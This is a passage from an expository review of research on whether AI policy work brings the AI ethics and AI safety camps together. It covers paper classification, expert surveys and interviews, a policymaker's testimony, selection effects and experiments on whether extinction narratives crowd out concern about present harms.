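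The exact counts depend on difficult judgments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's work by scoring 272 papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for how directly a paper discussed the other field and 0.38 for how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures partly measure how persuasive its reasons were.

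They also checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengagement, so they may have missed some bridging or confrontation. Such errors could easily change the order of the three rare modes but are unlikely to change the finding that most papers in each field don't engage with the other field.

Neither study covers policy staff as such, and a legislative aide or standards writer who never publishes research doesn't appear in either collection. Policy staff from the two camps could therefore be in regular contact even if the researchers remain far apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave the question of whether the communities themselves can come together to sociologists and anthropologists, who would have to do fieldwork. They add that funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation, none of which their study measures.

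### Surveys and interviews closer to policy

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) come closest to surveying the people who do day-to-day AI policy work. For *Governing rapid technological change*, they ran a two-round survey of 29 European AI governance experts in mid-2024. Five people from the European Commission or Parliament answered each round, alongside academics, think tank and charity staff, and a few people from industry.

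The experts agreed fairly well on what the EU should do. When asked how to keep AI regulation useful as the technology changes, 84 per cent rated sufficient enforcement resources as somewhat or very important. Eighty per cent opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation. They agreed less about harms. In the first round, 12 of 22 named the concentration of power in AI companies among the main risks to democratic societies, nine named bias and discrimination, and five named the safety and security of advanced AI. In their written comments, some worried mainly about harm to society in the near or medium term and others about long-term existential risk. They were also divided on whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced systems.

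This is roughly what the weak form of the claim predicts, because the experts could support stronger enforcement while worrying about different things. But the panel was small, and Ojanen and colleagues did not report the policymakers' answers separately. The second round used new questions and added participants, so its results cannot show whether anyone's priorities changed.

A much larger panel also failed to agree on common priorities. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from academia, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. The experts answered three rounds of questions in late 2025 and saw each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. When each expert chose three main concerns from a list of 24 risks, only 26.8 per cent chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Another 23.5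 per cent chose the centralisation of power, and 22.1 per cent chose disinformation. If the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5 per cent of experts would have chosen each risk.

The experts also estimated the severity of risks, but only those within their own expertise. The severity ranking therefore can't show whether a specialist in discrimination and a specialist in weapons would rank the two harms alike. Saeri and colleagues also don't compare people by camp or by job in their main results. Their data are public, so others could compare the experts by job if the files record where each one worked.

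In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers, including 25 who worked mainly on governance, and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than governance researchers. Governance researchers saw several risks, from the loss of human skills to extinction, as more imminent than technical and social researchers did, but the groups largely agreed on how serious the risks were.

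This could mean that governance work puts people in contact with other fields and perhaps gives them a similar view of the dangers. But a person's discipline doesn't show which camp they belong to, since a lawyer can work on extinction and an engineer can work on bias. Most respondents were academics, and Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so people who wanted nothing to do with the other camp were less likely to take part. Even there, one governance researcher complained that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another interviewee thought the conference hadn't quite managed to bridge the two camps that year.

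People in policy jobs may also see less of other people's work than the claim assumes. Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*, interviewed 15 people with scientific or technical training who worked on AI policy in the United States. When asked which efforts to make AI ethical they knew about, six could not identify a specific document or initiative. The other nine identified 21 between them, but one person mentioned ten of them. Most knew their own agency's work much better than anyone else's. An employee of NIST hoped the agency would one day create a framework for thinking about AI, apparently unaware that it had already published one.

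Weichert and colleagues finished their interviews before October 2023, when there was less AI policy to know about, and they did not ask about the divide between ethics and safety. Still, an official who barely knows what other agencies are doing is unlikely to absorb the other camp's concerns just by working on AI policy. The claim that policy work dissolves the divide is more plausible for people whose jobs require them to negotiate with the other camp.

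### One insider's testimony

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, served as acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the work on the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. In a podcast interview, *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (Nelson and Green, 2026), she described how her team wrote it. They published an article asking the public for its hopes and fears about AI, with an email address for replies. They also held discussions on subjects such as privacy and health care. For almost a year, every member of the team set aside two hours each Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including company staff, academics, rabbis and high school students.

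The Blueprint's first principle is safe and effective systems, and the others cover discrimination, privacy, explanations and access to a human. Nelson criticised the safety field's work on alignment as "quite narrow and technical", and called it "thin alignment". She also blamed part of the public's mistrust of AI on experts who released powerful products while warning of extinction. She did not claim that writing the Blueprint brought the ethics and safety camps together.

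Nelson's alternative, "thick alignment", would have developers think much earlier about how people will actually use a system. Developers who did this might have foreseen, for example, that lonely teenagers would form attachments to chatbots. She takes up the safety camp's central question but wants to answer it with the ethics camp's methods. She traces her interest in joining technical and social questions to her upbringing and her anthropology degree, both of which came long before her work in government.

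This is one person's recollection, and she was describing her own project to a sympathetic host, but it shows that someone can run an unusually open policy process and still think the other camp has misunderstood the problem. The co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety, who at first found policy work distasteful, also described a change in how he worked rather than in which harms he feared, though neither his account nor hers can show what usually happens.

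### Who chooses policy work

Even if a survey found that policy staff cared about the harms each camp worries about, policy work might not be the reason. Pragmatic people may be more likely to choose policy jobs. Someone who enjoys compromise may apply to work for a legislator, and someone who regards the other camp as dangerous or deluded may stay at a university. Employers may widen the difference between policy staff and academics by hiring people who get on with everyone.

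Suppose 30 of 100 safety researchers also care a lot about discrimination. Twenty of the 100 take policy jobs, including 15 of the 30 who already cared. A survey five years later would find that 75 per cent of the policy staff cared a lot about discrimination, compared with 19 per cent of those who had stayed in research. Policy work would appear to have changed people's priorities, even though nobody had changed their mind.

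Weichert and colleagues interviewed scientists and engineers who had already moved into policy, starting their search with former holders of a science policy fellowship. Their interviews therefore cannot show how policy work would affect a scientist who had never wanted to leave the laboratory.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Advocacy groups may hire people for their strong commitment to a cause, which could make policy staff look more divided than researchers. Selection therefore makes comparisons between policy staff and researchers unreliable, but it doesn't show that policy work has no effect. A civil servant who started out indifferent to both camps, for example, might learn a great deal from each.

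Researchers could use fellowships to separate the two explanations, because fellowships often turn away qualified people. They could ask all the applicants to rank a list of harms, ask again two years later, and compare those who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups would have been similar at the start, so if the fellows had moved closer to the other camp and the rejected applicants had not, policy work would be a much more likely cause.

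### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Much of the quarrel rests on the fear that, because attention is scarce, talk of extinction makes people worry less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in 2025 by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments on this question with 10,800 participants in total. Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then asked how worried people were about different dangers.

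Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Overall, they were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risks. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the fear that attention to catastrophe distracts people from present harms, at least for members of the public who read a few headlines. It doesn't rule out a slower effect from years of news coverage.

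The experiments test a premise of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety, but they don't test whether policy work ends the dispute. The participants were not negotiating bills, and they could worry about a second danger without giving anything up. Legislative sessions and foundation budgets are limited, so time and money can be scarce even when people are concerned about both dangers.
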